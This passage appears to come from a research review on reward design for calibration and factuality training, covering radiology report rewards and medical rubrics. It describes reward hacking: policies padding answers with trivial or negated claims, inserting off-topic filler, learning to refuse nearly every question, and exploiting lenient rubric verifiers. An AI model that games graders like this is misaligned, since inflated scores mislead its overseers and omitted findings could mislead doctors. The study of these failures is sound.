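The first term rewards a correct answer. The second, known as the Brier score, penalises the gap between the confidence and the outcome. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the average reward works out as

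$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q - p)^2,$$

which is highest when the model picks the likeliest answer and sets $q = p$.

Suppose patients with this X-ray have pneumonia 30% of the time:

| Answer | Confidence | Reward if pneumonia | Reward if not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| Pneumonia | 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| No pneumonia | 100% | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
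| No pneumonia | 70% | −0.49 | 0.91 | 0.49 |

Stating the true confidence in either answer earns a higher reward than claiming certainty. The reward is also higher for "no pneumonia" than for "pneumonia", because "no pneumonia" is more likely. But a doctor who saw "no pneumonia" without the 70% confidence would lose the warning that "Pneumonia is possible" gives, so the number has to stay with the answer.

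The reward needs both terms. With the Brier score alone, a model can avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports this outcome for a small Qwen model. On medium-difficulty questions, its accuracy was zero and its Brier score was almost perfect, whereas the combined reward gave 63% accuracy.

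Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% after training for correctness alone. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.03 instead of 0.37. Much of the improvement carried over to other kinds of question, where the error was 0.21 instead of 0.46, but the stated confidence was still far from actual accuracy.

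In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) first told the model how confident it had to be before answering, and penalised wrong answers more heavily when that threshold was high. But the threshold had little effect on the model's behaviour. They got better results by having the model state its confidence and averaging the reward over all thresholds. This average is algebraically the same as Damani and colleagues' reward.

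Later work still uses the formula, but may soon stop using it. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on it by also using the confidence expressed in the model's reasoning. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds rewards that depend on confidence across many questions, and reports that once these are added, dropping the Brier term makes little difference or even helps.

Long answers need a confidence for each statement. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, have the model put a score from 0 to 10 after every sentence, and a fact-checker rates how true the sentence is. With both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the core of the reward for confidence $q$ and truth rating $f$ is

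$$f\log q + (1-f)\log(1-q).$$

A logarithmic scoring rule gives a false sentence about −2.3 if the model stated it with 90% confidence and −0.1 at 10%, so it penalizes confident errors much more than errors marked as doubtful. But the reward depends on the fact-checker's verdicts. If the fact-checker tends to reject true negated claims, training would lower the model's confidence in its own correct negated claims.

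### Turning numbers into words

Most readers expect words like "possibly" or "probably" rather than a score after each sentence. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) train a model to attach a numerical confidence to each sentence, then have another model rewrite the text with matching hedges. The training reward doesn't depend on the wording of the hedges, which keeps the model from learning to repeat the same few.

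Their main target is faithful calibration, which means that a model's stated confidence matches how consistently it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. A model that made the same wrong diagnosis every time would be faithfully calibrated if it said it was certain. The researchers therefore include separate rewards for accuracy and for confidence that matches accuracy.

A grader could also turn hedges into numbers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has several models rate a sentence's confidence from 0 to 100 based only on its wording. The grader could then apply the Brier penalty to ordinary text, but the penalty would depend on how the models rate each phrase. If the patient does not have pneumonia, the penalty for "Pneumonia is possible" is 0.09 when the models rate it at 30% and 0.25 when they rate it at 50%.

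One outcome can't show whether "possibly" was the right word, but many outcomes can. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) groups a question-answering system's answers by the hedge it used:

| Wording | Correct, Qwen version | Correct, Llama version |
|---|---|---|
| "Confident", "certainly" | 79.9% | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 41.7% | 51.2% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 28.3% | 30.0% |
| No hedge word | 58.7% | 61.1% |

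The three levels of wording are in the right order for both versions, so a grader that strips them loses useful information. But the Qwen version used none of these words in 67% of its answers. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) finds a similar gap when models hedge without being told to. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, yet three-quarters of all wrong answers had no hedge.

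## How a model in training gains from these errors

Training favours answers that score above average, so a verifier that consistently misjudges negated claims lets the policy raise its score without becoming more accurate. If the verifier accepts negated claims too easily, the policy can score higher by adding them. A verifier that rejects them too often instead rewards the policy for leaving them out, even when they are true and the reader needs them.

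### When an extra negated claim raises precision

Suppose an answer has $n$ claims and the verifier accepts $s$ of them. The policy adds $k$ negated claims, each of which the verifier accepts with probability $a$. Expected precision changes by

$$\frac{s+ak}{n+k} - \frac{s}{n} = \frac{k}{n+k}\left(a - \frac{s}{n}\right).$$

This is positive whenever $a$ is greater than $s/n$, so the model gains from padding if the verifier accepts the new claims at a higher rate than the rest of the answer. Whether the new claims are true matters only if it affects $a$.

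Here is the effect on an answer with 12 accepted claims out of 20:

| Answer | Accepted claims (expected) | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 of 20 | 0.60 |
| With ten negated claims, $a = 0.95$ | 21.5 of 30 | 0.72 |
| With ten negated claims, $a = 0.05$ | 12.5 of 30 | 0.42 |

If the other three answers in a group of four scored 0.60, the padded answer in the second row would score about 0.09 above the group's average, so training would make padding more likely.

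The third row can also be read in reverse. Suppose the policy starts with the 30-claim answer, whose ten negated claims are all true and useful. Under this strict verifier, deleting those ten claims raises precision from 0.42 to 0.60.

The threshold moves during training because it equals the policy's current precision. When Chen and colleagues used VeriScore as a reward, average precision rose from 45% to 68%. A type of claim that the verifier accepted 60% of the time would have raised the average answer's precision at the start and lowered it by the end.

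Adding recall makes padding pay more. While an answer has fewer than $K$ supported claims, the combined score simplifies to

$$F_1@K = \frac{2s}{n+K},$$

and an extra claim raises it whenever $a$ is greater than $s/(n+K)$, which is half the current score. With $K$ set to 20, the original answer scores 0.60, so any claim with more than a 30% chance of acceptance helps. Ten negated claims with $a = 0.95$ raise the score to about 0.83. Once the answer has $K$ supported claims, the threshold goes back to being its precision.

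A policy with an incentive to pad its answers won't necessarily do so. FactAlign, one of the five training methods that Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce, treats an answer as desirable if its $F_1@100$ is above the model's own average. The starting model averaged about 46 claims per answer, 30.5 of them supported, so adding any claim with more than about a 21% chance of acceptance would have raised its expected score. Yet the released FactAlign model makes about 45 claims per answer, and its precision is 0.73, up from 0.675.

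### Easy negatives need no knowledge of the case

A policy can easily pad its output with negated claims because many of them are true of almost everyone. A biography can say that its subject never won a Nobel Prize, never led a country and never competed in the Olympics. A patient summary can rule out ten diseases that each affect one patient in a hundred. On average, 9.9 of those ten claims will be true, even if the policy generates them without using the patient's record.

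Useful negated claims are usually less certain. "There is no effusion" matters most when a patient is short of breath and might well have one. A model that adds the negated claims most likely to be true will therefore tend to add the least informative ones.

However, the reward depends on whether the verifier accepts the claim. A verifier that requires explicit support would usually reject an easy negative even when it is true, while one that treats the lack of any mention in the source as support would accept it.

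Earlier experiments suggest how much $a$ could vary. Without a coverage rule, Gemma-4-12B's over-closure rate on CROWN-QA was 76% and Claude Haiku 4.5's was 41%. If, as verifiers, they accepted absence claims at these rates, adding such claims to an answer with precision 0.60 would raise the reward with Gemma but lower it with Haiku. The four small models that Seo and colleagues tested accepted only 6% to 31% of true negated texts. With such verifiers, a policy with a precision of 0.60 would increase its reward by deleting its true negated claims. These are extrapolations, since neither experiment used the models to compute a reward.

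### What factuality rewards have taught policies

Chen and colleagues point out that rewarding precision alone can discourage detail. A policy can raise its expected precision by stating only its most reliable claims and leaving out the doubtful ones. If every claim were equally reliable, length would not affect expected precision.

They also trained Llama 3.1 8B with different combinations of the three terms in their reward. The figures are averages over six benchmarks, and the win rate is the share of comparisons with the untrained model's answers that the trained model won, according to GPT-4o:

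| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and comparison ($\mu = 0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

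Training on precision alone reduced the total number of claims by about 12%, but the number of supported claims rose, so the second row doesn't show the loss of detail described elsewhere in the paper.

The third row has the highest precision and the lowest win rate. The researchers looked at these answers and found more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. This is an observed case of a policy learning to pad its answers to score higher with a factuality grader. The researchers don't report how many of the added statements were negated.

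The main results use the version in the fourth row, which gives the detail term no weight. Even this version could reward adding easy negatives. With 1 added to the denominator, the original 12-out-of-20 answer scores 0.57 for precision, and the padded version with $a = 0.95$ scores 0.69. The comparison term is worth at most 0.1, so the padded answer would score slightly higher overall even if the padding turned a win over the reference answer into a loss.

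Amatya and colleagues call supported but irrelevant claims "filler". They found it in 178 to 223 of the 490 biographies (about two fifths) from each method that wrote long answers. Under Chen and colleagues' method, the reward rose with the number of filler claims. In one biography from their first training run, the model wrote that it had no information about the garden designer Diego Suarez, then described what garden designers do and named some famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term. A typical biography from the same method had a precision of about 0.34, so even with the 0.1 bonus for beating the reference answer, its reward would have been less than half as large.

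These counts don't show that training caused the filler, because the untrained model produced it too. In biographies, the relevance filter removed about 12% of the untrained model's supported claims and 11% of those from the model trained with Chen and colleagues' reward. On more varied questions, it removed 20% of the untrained model's and 25% of the trained model's. The filter is also too strict. Where two human annotators agreed on a claim's relevance, only 55% of the filter's removals were correct.

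All the filler claims printed in the paper are affirmative, such as "Garden designers consider the climate when designing gardens." The negative statements in the printed answers are disclaimers about the model's own knowledge, such as "I don't have any information". The researchers don't count negated and affirmative filler separately, so some unprinted examples may be negated.

VeriScore may also give higher scores to affirmative filler than to negated filler, because a web search easily finds support for a general statement about garden designers but rarely for the statement that Diego Suarez never led a country. The lack of negated filler in these examples is therefore weak evidence about graders that treat silence as support.

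### A reward that taught models to stop answering

The same reproduction study contains a clear case of learned silence. KnowRL, another of the five methods, gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining to answer. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, attempting an answer earns on average

$$2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1.$$

This is less than 1 whenever $p$ is below two thirds, so on hard questions the model should decline.

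In four of Amatya and colleagues' training runs, the models declined 97% to 100% of questions by the last fifth of training, and their average output had shrunk from 344 tokens to 89. A fifth run combined the preliminary training stage described in the original paper with that paper's lower learning rate, and refusals stayed at about 0.2%. The reward favored refusal in all five runs, but the training setup determined whether the model learned to refuse.

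The released KnowRL model also shows how declining questions can raise a published score. It declined 93% of 500 SimpleQA questions, compared with 10% for the model it started from. Its correct answers fell from nine to two, but its reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because the measure leaves out declined questions.

A policy that declines every question is easy to spot. Omitting a negative finding from an otherwise full answer is harder to notice, because an answer without "no known drug allergies" looks normal.

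### Teaching models to state the obvious

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed that trivial claims inflate precision. In their simplest example, a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times scores 100%. ChatGPT's biography of the footballer Adil Rami scored 81.5%, but when they asked it for obvious facts about him, repeated in different words, the result scored 100%.

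They then trained two models to write like this without being asked. After writing a few examples by hand, they used Mistral 7B to generate many more, and trained Mistral 7B and the much smaller GPT-2 on the results. CORE is a filter that removes trivial and repeated claims before the verifier sees them. These are the FActScores with and without it:

| Text | FActScore | With CORE |
|---|---|---|
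| Mistral, ordinary biographies | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trivial facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 contains very little information about the people in these biographies, yet its trivial facts scored well above Mistral's ordinary biographies. In another test, Jiang and colleagues made about half of the supported claims in a set of biographies false. Adding enough trivial sentences to the altered biographies raised their FActScore above that of the originals, but this didn't happen with CORE.

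The models learned this style by imitating examples. The experiment therefore shows that padding can inflate the score, but not whether a policy trained on the score would learn to pad without examples.

CORE gives each claim a weight based on how surprising it is:

$$w(c) = -\log P(c \mid H),$$

where $H$ is a list of statements that are true of nearly every subject, such as "this is a person" or "this person breathes". The filter drops claims that follow from the list. From the rest, it selects the set with the greatest total weight in which no claim implies another.

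Easy negatives would probably pass both checks. "She never won a Nobel Prize" doesn't follow from her being a person, and it neither implies nor follows from "She never led a country". A low weight wouldn't remove such a claim either, because CORE keeps even unsurprising claims if they don't overlap with others, and the final precision counts every selected claim equally. A developer could add common negatives to the list, but an almost unlimited number would remain. The filter could also remove useful claims. A developer might list "The patient has no known drug allergies" as trivial because it is true of most patients, but a doctor about to prescribe penicillin needs that information. To remove the incentive, a scoring rule would have to account for how useful a claim is as well as how surprising it is.

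### Rubrics with negative criteria

A rubric can make expected content explicit. For each prompt, it lists criteria with weights, and a verifier judges which criteria the answer meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this reward:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the verifier judges that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, and an answer earns the criterion's full weight when the verifier doesn't find that fault.

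Suppose a rubric for the example record has two criteria, "mentions the warfarin" with weight 6 and "says that there is no effusion" with weight −4. All three summaries below mention the warfarin:

| What the summary says about the effusion | Reward, correct verifier | Reward, verifier misses the fault |
|---|---|---|
| There is an effusion | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| There is no effusion | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Nothing | 1.0 | 1.0 |

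If the verifier overlooks the false denial, the policy loses no reward for it. The last row shows a separate problem that remains even when the verifier makes no mistakes. The summary that omits the effusion gets the same reward as the one that reports it, because the rubric penalises only the false denial. Adding a criterion that rewards mentioning the effusion would fix this.

This credit can be large. When Mahmoud and colleagues rescored HealthBench answers so that avoiding a fault earned points, the untrained model's score rose from 0.212 to 0.474 on the same answers. A bonus that every answer receives has no effect on training, but there is a danger when answers that contain a fault still receive the bonus.

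The worked example follows from the formula, but it did not occur in their training runs because every criterion in the training data had a positive weight. They did observe how a policy exploits a verifier that gives too much credit.

### How exploitation grew during training

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. They trained on each set twice, once with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. They then checked the results with three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that had no part in the reward.

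Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit. The exploitation rate is the share of that new credit, by weight, that all three outside models rejected:

| Subject | GPT-4o-mini as verifier | GPT-OSS-120B as verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

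With GPT-4o-mini as the medical verifier, the rate rose by about 25 points for the larger policies too, those with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Scores on HealthBench, which wasn't used in training, peaked at step 200 under the weak verifier and then declined.

On the untrained model's medical answers, only 10.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts wrongly gave credit. This figure isn't directly comparable with the exploitation rate, which uses a stricter definition of a wrong credit and counts only new credits. Still, an audit before training can make a verifier look much safer than it turns out to be. The same could apply to negated claims, since a small error rate on ordinary answers is weak evidence of the error rate on answers that a policy has adapted to the verifier's errors.

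The researchers used GPT-5.4 and a smaller model to sort all 53,447 wrong credits by cause. In 34.6% of them, the verifier treated something unstated as if the answer had stated it. This group has two parts:

- In 17.9% of all cases, the answer never made the required claim, and the verifier inferred it from context.
- In 16.6%, the answer made the main claim but left out a required reason, contrast or qualifier.

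Both errors can affect how negative statements are graded. If a criterion requires "no known drug allergies", a verifier that infers this from a penicillin prescription gives credit to a summary that never mentions allergies. If the criterion is "no effusion on this scan", the verifier may accept "no effusion". In either case, training does less to encourage the policy to write the full statement. The paper doesn't report how many of these errors involved negative content.

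The proportions of the different errors varied little during training or between verifiers. The policy accumulated more wrong credits of every kind, with no sign that it specialised in leaving things unstated.

### Rubrics mostly reward adding things

A better verifier didn't solve the whole problem. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The judges without the rubric rated the trained model higher than the untrained one for completeness (5.63 vs. 4.56 on a seven-point scale) but lower for factual correctness (4.00 vs. 4.85).

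Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics are partly to blame. Criteria that require something to appear in the answer carried 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% went to what they call absence-based criteria, which require the judge to check that the answer is correct or that it leaves something out. Absence-based criteria are different from absence claims. A criterion such as "states that no trial has tested this drug" requires an absence claim to appear, so it belongs to the first group.

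During training, answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for content that should appear and fell slightly for content that should be absent. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers such as advice to see a doctor. A stock disclaimer resembles an easy negative because the model can add it without using any details of the case. These results are correlations, and the researchers didn't test the explanation by training on a rebalanced rubric.

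*LongTraceRL* (2026) provides a more direct comparison. It trains a policy on questions about long documents and normally gives a rubric reward only to correct answers. When it gave the reward to wrong answers too, the average benchmark score fell from 59.0 to 57.1, and the policy shifted towards listing names from the documents that resembled the expected names. The policy was again adding positive content that the rubric might credit.

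### Errors that leave the reward unchanged

A reward can also fail by giving a policy no reason to correct an error. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) copied answers that OpenAI's o3 had written to medical questions and inserted a single error into each copy. The 13 kinds of error included wrong doses, missed contraindications and omissions. Twelve clinical reviewers checked 117 pairs of original and altered answers, and in 80.3% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

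The researchers scored both versions with each benchmark's own rubric, and ties were the most common result on all three benchmarks. On HealthBench, paired discrimination was only 0.599. The original scored higher in a majority of pairs for only three of the 13 kinds of error.

A tied score removes the incentive to avoid the error but doesn't reward making it. A policy could still learn the error if it came with something the rubric rewards, such as a longer list of treatments. Farrow and colleagues tested only the scoring, so their results don't show this happening.

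Rubrics were better at detecting an error when they named the fact it changed. In a separate test with highly specific rubrics, removing the criteria that checked particular facts lowered discrimination on difficult errors from 0.792 to 0.662 and raised the share of ties from 3.6% to 39%. By the same reasoning, a rubric is likely to catch a false "no effusion" only if one of its criteria mentions the effusion.

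The researchers also ran a simplified version of SAFE on 380 pairs where the rubric had given a tie. It extracted the error as a claim in 88.7% of cases and found no support for it in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors. But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had checked those answers for errors, so some of the flags may have been correct. The test did not cover omissions.

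Farrow and colleagues cite a study by Sharma, *RubricRobustness* (2026), which found that HealthBench scores change sharply when someone negates sentences in an answer, but much less when someone adds irrelevant material. This suggests that a policy scored by rubrics would lose reward for reversing its correct statements but might lose very little for adding true but useless negatives.

### No training run has yet shown the effect for negatives

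A limited search found no training run in which a policy demonstrably learned to add or drop negated claims to raise its score from a text grader, though it could easily have missed one. The observed behaviours are off-topic filler, refusals, and answers that receive credit for things they don't include. The gains from adding easy negated claims and dropping useful ones are predicted from arithmetic and measured verifier errors. Radiology rewards that count an unmentioned finding as normal create a related incentive to leave findings out.

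A policy might also fail to learn a strategy that would raise its score, because training can only reinforce answers that the policy already writes sometimes. Suppose 5% of its answers contain a run of easy negatives. With four answers per question, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment, about 19% of questions would get at least one such answer. With the 16 answers that Mahmoud and colleagues used, about 56% would. If the policy almost never wrote such answers, training might first reinforce another way to raise the score, such as adding general facts about garden designers.

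Amatya and colleagues released their data and trained models, so researchers could run an early test by counting the negated claims in answers from before and after training and checking how often the verifier accepted them. If negated claims increased mainly among those that are true of almost anyone, that would suggest padding. If true, relevant negatives became less common, that would suggest the policy had learned to avoid them. Showing that the grader caused either change would require two training runs that differ only in how the grader treats negated claims.

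## Radiology rewards, where silence can count as a normal finding

Radiology is the best place to see how training treats negative statements. A radiology report is a doctor's written interpretation of an X-ray or scan, and much of it rules out problems. In the Pittsburgh records described earlier, most mentions of pleural effusion and pneumothorax were denials. Chest X-ray reports draw on a fairly short list of findings, so researchers can tell which ones a report leaves out. Several groups have trained models to write such reports, using rewards that depend on tools that automatically extract findings.

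Radiology rewards compare the model's report with a reference report that a radiologist wrote about the same image, rather than searching for evidence. Either report can leave a finding unmentioned, so the reward needs a rule for scoring silence.

### From a report to fourteen labels

Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, built a rule-based labeler for chest X-ray reports. It covers 14 "observations": twelve abnormalities, medical devices such as pacemakers, and "No Finding". It works in three stages:

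1. It searches the report's summary for phrases that radiologists have listed for each observation.
2. It classifies each mention. Rules for uncertainty run first, then rules for negation, then more rules for uncertainty. A mention that matches no rule counts as positive.
3. It gives each observation one label. The label is positive if any mention is positive, otherwise uncertain if any mention is uncertain, and otherwise negative if any mention is negative. If the report never mentions the observation, the label is blank.

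The order of the rules matters for phrases like "cannot exclude pneumothorax". A negation rule for "exclude" would label the pneumothorax negative, but a rule for "cannot exclude" runs first and labels it uncertain.

Unlike the other labels, "No Finding" is positive whenever no abnormality is labeled positive or uncertain, so a report gets this label whether it rules out every abnormality or mentions none.

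The labeler's pooled F1 was 0.952 for negative labels and 0.848 for uncertain ones on 1,000 reports from the hospital where the researchers developed it. But like ConText, it treats a finding as present when it misses a negation. *CheXbert* (Smit, Jain et al., 2020) gives the example "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture", which the labeler marks as positive for fracture. A reward that used this label would treat a correct denial of a fracture as an invented finding and penalize it.

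CheXbert replaces the rules with a BERT model that assigns the same labels. It was trained first on the older labeler's output and then on 1,000 reports labelled by radiologists. On reports from another hospital, it scored 0.798, compared with 0.743 for the rules and 0.805 for a radiologist. It is also about ten times faster than the rules on an ordinary processor, which matters when it is used as a reward.

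### Whether "negative" and "blank" stay separate

Both labelers distinguish a denied finding from an unmentioned one, but later steps can lose the distinction. Irvin and colleagues' table of the dataset lists only positive, uncertain and negative cases. Their shares add up to 100%, so the negatives must include the unmentioned findings. When Smit and colleagues tested CheXbert, they kept denied and unmentioned findings apart by computing separate F1 scores for positive, negative and uncertain labels and averaging them.

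Rewards can merge them too. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, reduce CheXbert's labels to positive or negative and use the reward

$$R = F_1(\text{labels of the new report}, \text{labels of the reference}) + \gamma\,\text{BLEU},$$

where BLEU measures shared wording. With $TP$ for observations that are positive in both reports, $FP$ for those positive only in the new report and $FN$ for those positive only in the reference,

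$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}.$$

Observations that are negative in both reports don't appear in this formula. A correct denial therefore earns nothing, and neither does silence.

The exception is a reference that describes a normal chest, where the only positive label is "No Finding". Under the original labeler's rule, a report that said only "This is a chest X-ray" would get the same label and an $F_1$ of 1, as would a report that ruled out every abnormality. CheXbert learned the label from examples, so it might label the one-sentence report differently.

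Lu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to zero in the first phase of training and to a small value in the second. The BLEU term gives the policy some reward for denials, because the references contain many. But the researchers regard most words in these reports as template-like and uninformative. One version of their method gives extra weight to the words that most affect CheXbert's predictions for diseases the patient has, which does nothing to encourage useful denials. Trained on a fifth of the usual data, the method reached an F1 of 0.516 on a standard collection. That score measures disease detection and doesn't show whether the model kept its correct denials.

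### How RadGraph marks absence

*RadGraph* (2021), the other common extractor, keeps denials. It marks words in a report as anatomy or observations, labels each observation "definitely present", "uncertain" or "definitely absent", and records how the marked words, called entities, relate to each other. In "no pleural effusion", "effusion" is a definitely absent observation located at "pleural", which is anatomy. According to *Toward expanding the scope of radiology report summarization to multiple anatomies* (2022), the language model that applies this scheme to new reports was trained on 14,579 entities and 10,889 relations from radiologists' annotations. RadGraph F1 measures how far the entities and relations in two reports overlap.

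An invented example shows what each metric can distinguish. Two models each write a report about the same X-ray. The first writes "The heart is enlarged. There is no pleural effusion." The second writes only "The heart is enlarged." The reference also describes an enlarged heart, and the table covers three possibilities for the effusion. The label score treats blank and negative labels as the same, and the RadGraph score is simplified to count only matching entities, not relations.

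| Reference on the effusion | New report on the effusion | Label F1 | RadGraph F1, entities only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pleural effusion | denies it | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No pleural effusion | silent | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Pleural effusion | denies it | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Pleural effusion | silent | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Not mentioned | denies it | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Not mentioned | silent | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The label score is always the same for a report that denies an effusion and one that doesn't mention it. If the patient has an effusion, both reports get the same penalty, although the false denial is more likely to mislead a doctor.

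RadGraph F1 does score denial and silence differently, but it sometimes ranks them in the wrong order. When the patient has an effusion, a false denial scores higher than silence because the word "pleural" still matches. When the radiologist didn't mention effusions, a correct denial lowers the score. The metric rewards denials that the radiologist also wrote down, which aren't necessarily the true or useful ones.

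### Rewards that went wrong

In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) trained the same chest X-ray model, RadVLM, with four different rewards. BERTScore and GLEU compare wording, while RadCliQ combines a wording comparison with CheXbert labels and RadGraph F1.

| Reward | Average report length (characters) | CheXbert F1 (pooled) | RadGraph F1 |
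|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 207 | 49.0 | 19.0 |
| RadCliQ | 171 | 57.0 | 25.8 |
| BERTScore | 206 | 56.5 | 23.9 |
| GLEU | 209 | 56.0 | 25.3 |
| RadGraph F1 | 93 | 34.1 | 20.1 |

Training on RadGraph F1 alone cut the reports to less than half their length and made every other measure worse, which the researchers call a strong sign of reward hacking. Even RadGraph F1 was lower than with the other three rewards, though training used a stricter version of the metric than the one reported in the table.

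It isn't clear why the reports became so short. As with $F_1@K$, adding an entity should raise the expected reward here if it has more than about a 10% chance of matching, which favours longer reports. The researchers also don't say what the model stopped writing. It probably dropped more than denials, because dropping only those would leave CheXbert F1 almost unchanged if that score treats blank and negative as the same label.

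*REVA-PO* (Guo, Tahir and Wang, 2026) shows that RadGraph F1 can also score a string of keywords above a readable report. In its example, the reference report describes clear lungs, no pleural effusion or pneumonia, and a normal heart and bones. A readable report with nearly the same content scores 0.500, while a string of repeated keywords, including "pneumonia no no no effusion effusion no", scores 0.750. The extractor evidently gives credit for the right words even when a reader couldn't tell what each "no" applies to.

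The paper presents the keyword string as an illustration, not as the output of a trained model. When Guo and colleagues trained on RadGraph F1, the model's CheXpert F1 rose slightly, from 0.474 to 0.480, so the reward doesn't always ruin a model. When they used CheXpert F1 as the reward, training collapsed early, which they attribute to large differences in score between reports on the same image. Lu and colleagues trained successfully with a similar reward, so this collapse isn't inevitable.

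Guo and colleagues instead chose BLEU-4, which compares sequences of up to four words. Training with it raised CheXpert F1 to 0.506. Before training, BLEU-4 and CheXpert F1 agreed in 76% of cases on whether a report was better or worse than the others for the same image. But BLEU-4 is insensitive to a single wrong negation. A 40-word report contains 37 four-word sequences, and changing one word affects at most four of them. A report that replaced "no" with "small" before "pleural effusion" could keep most of its score.

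### Matching abnormal findings only

Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues (2026), in *RadAgent*, deliberately leave normal findings out of part of their reward. RadAgent writes reports on chest CT scans by drafting a report and then checking it with a set of image-analysis tools. The part of its reward that measures report quality is

$$R_{\text{quality}} = F1_{18} + F1_{\text{abnorm}}.$$

The first term compares labels for 18 common conditions. The second uses a language model to list the abnormal findings in both reports and match them. A finding with the right condition but a wrong detail, such as its location, gets half credit.

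Suppose the reference has an enlarged heart and a left-sided effusion, and the new report mentions only a right-sided effusion. Precision on abnormal findings is 0.50, recall is 0.25 and F1 is 0.33. Adding twenty denials, true or false, wouldn't change that score. This removes the incentive to pad a report with easy negatives, but it also gives no credit for a denial that a doctor needs.

The researchers also chose not to evaluate their reports with GREEN, a metric in which a language model counts matching findings. GREEN gave normal and abnormal findings equal weight, so a template full of normal statements could score well while missing the disease. A concise report could score badly for leaving out the many normal findings listed in the reference. The researchers argue that doctors generally take silence about a condition to mean that the radiologist didn't see it.

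RadAgent's macro-averaged F1 on the 18 conditions was 5.8 points higher than that of CT-Chat, the model that writes its first draft. The comparison can't isolate the effect of rewarding matched abnormal findings, since RadAgent also has tools and other reward terms. It also doesn't measure whether the reports include the right denials.

### An experiment on unmentioned findings

In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph*, Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view, that silence about an effusion establishes neither its presence nor its absence. The disagreement is partly about how much of the image was examined. A radiologist has normally looked at all of it, so silence about a major finding is informative, but we can't assume that a model has done the same.

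Their experiment reverses the usual arrangement, in which the policy writes the claims. Here the policy writes the evidence, and the claims come from radiologists' reports:

1. The policy, Qwen3-VL-8B, looks at an X-ray and fills in a checklist of 12 findings. Each entry gives presence or absence, the side, an optional position and a short note. The prompt asks for all 12, but the policy can leave some out.
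2. A program puts the checklist into a "training format", which lists the findings in a fixed order and enters every unmentioned one as absent.
3. A verifier reads the checklist and a sentence such as "No pleural effusion", but never sees the X-ray. It decides whether the checklist supports the sentence.
4. The policy gets a reward of 1 if the verdict agrees with the label from the patient's report, and 0 otherwise.

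The policy is never given the sentence, so it can't tailor the checklist to it. The verifier is a copy of the same model, kept fixed during training.

The second step came from an earlier failure. At first, the researchers scored any malformed checklist as wrong. The policy learned to produce valid checklists with all 12 findings, but hardly changed which ones it marked as present. Repairing the format automatically stopped formatting errors from affecting the reward, but it also meant that leaving a finding out earned exactly the same reward as marking it absent.

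### Matched pairs and the Youden index

Each test sentence comes with two X-rays from different patients. Their labels agree on 11 findings and differ on the one in the sentence, so the sentence matches the label of one X-ray and contradicts the label of the other. The researchers score these matched pairs with a version of the Youden index:

$$Y = G - B,$$

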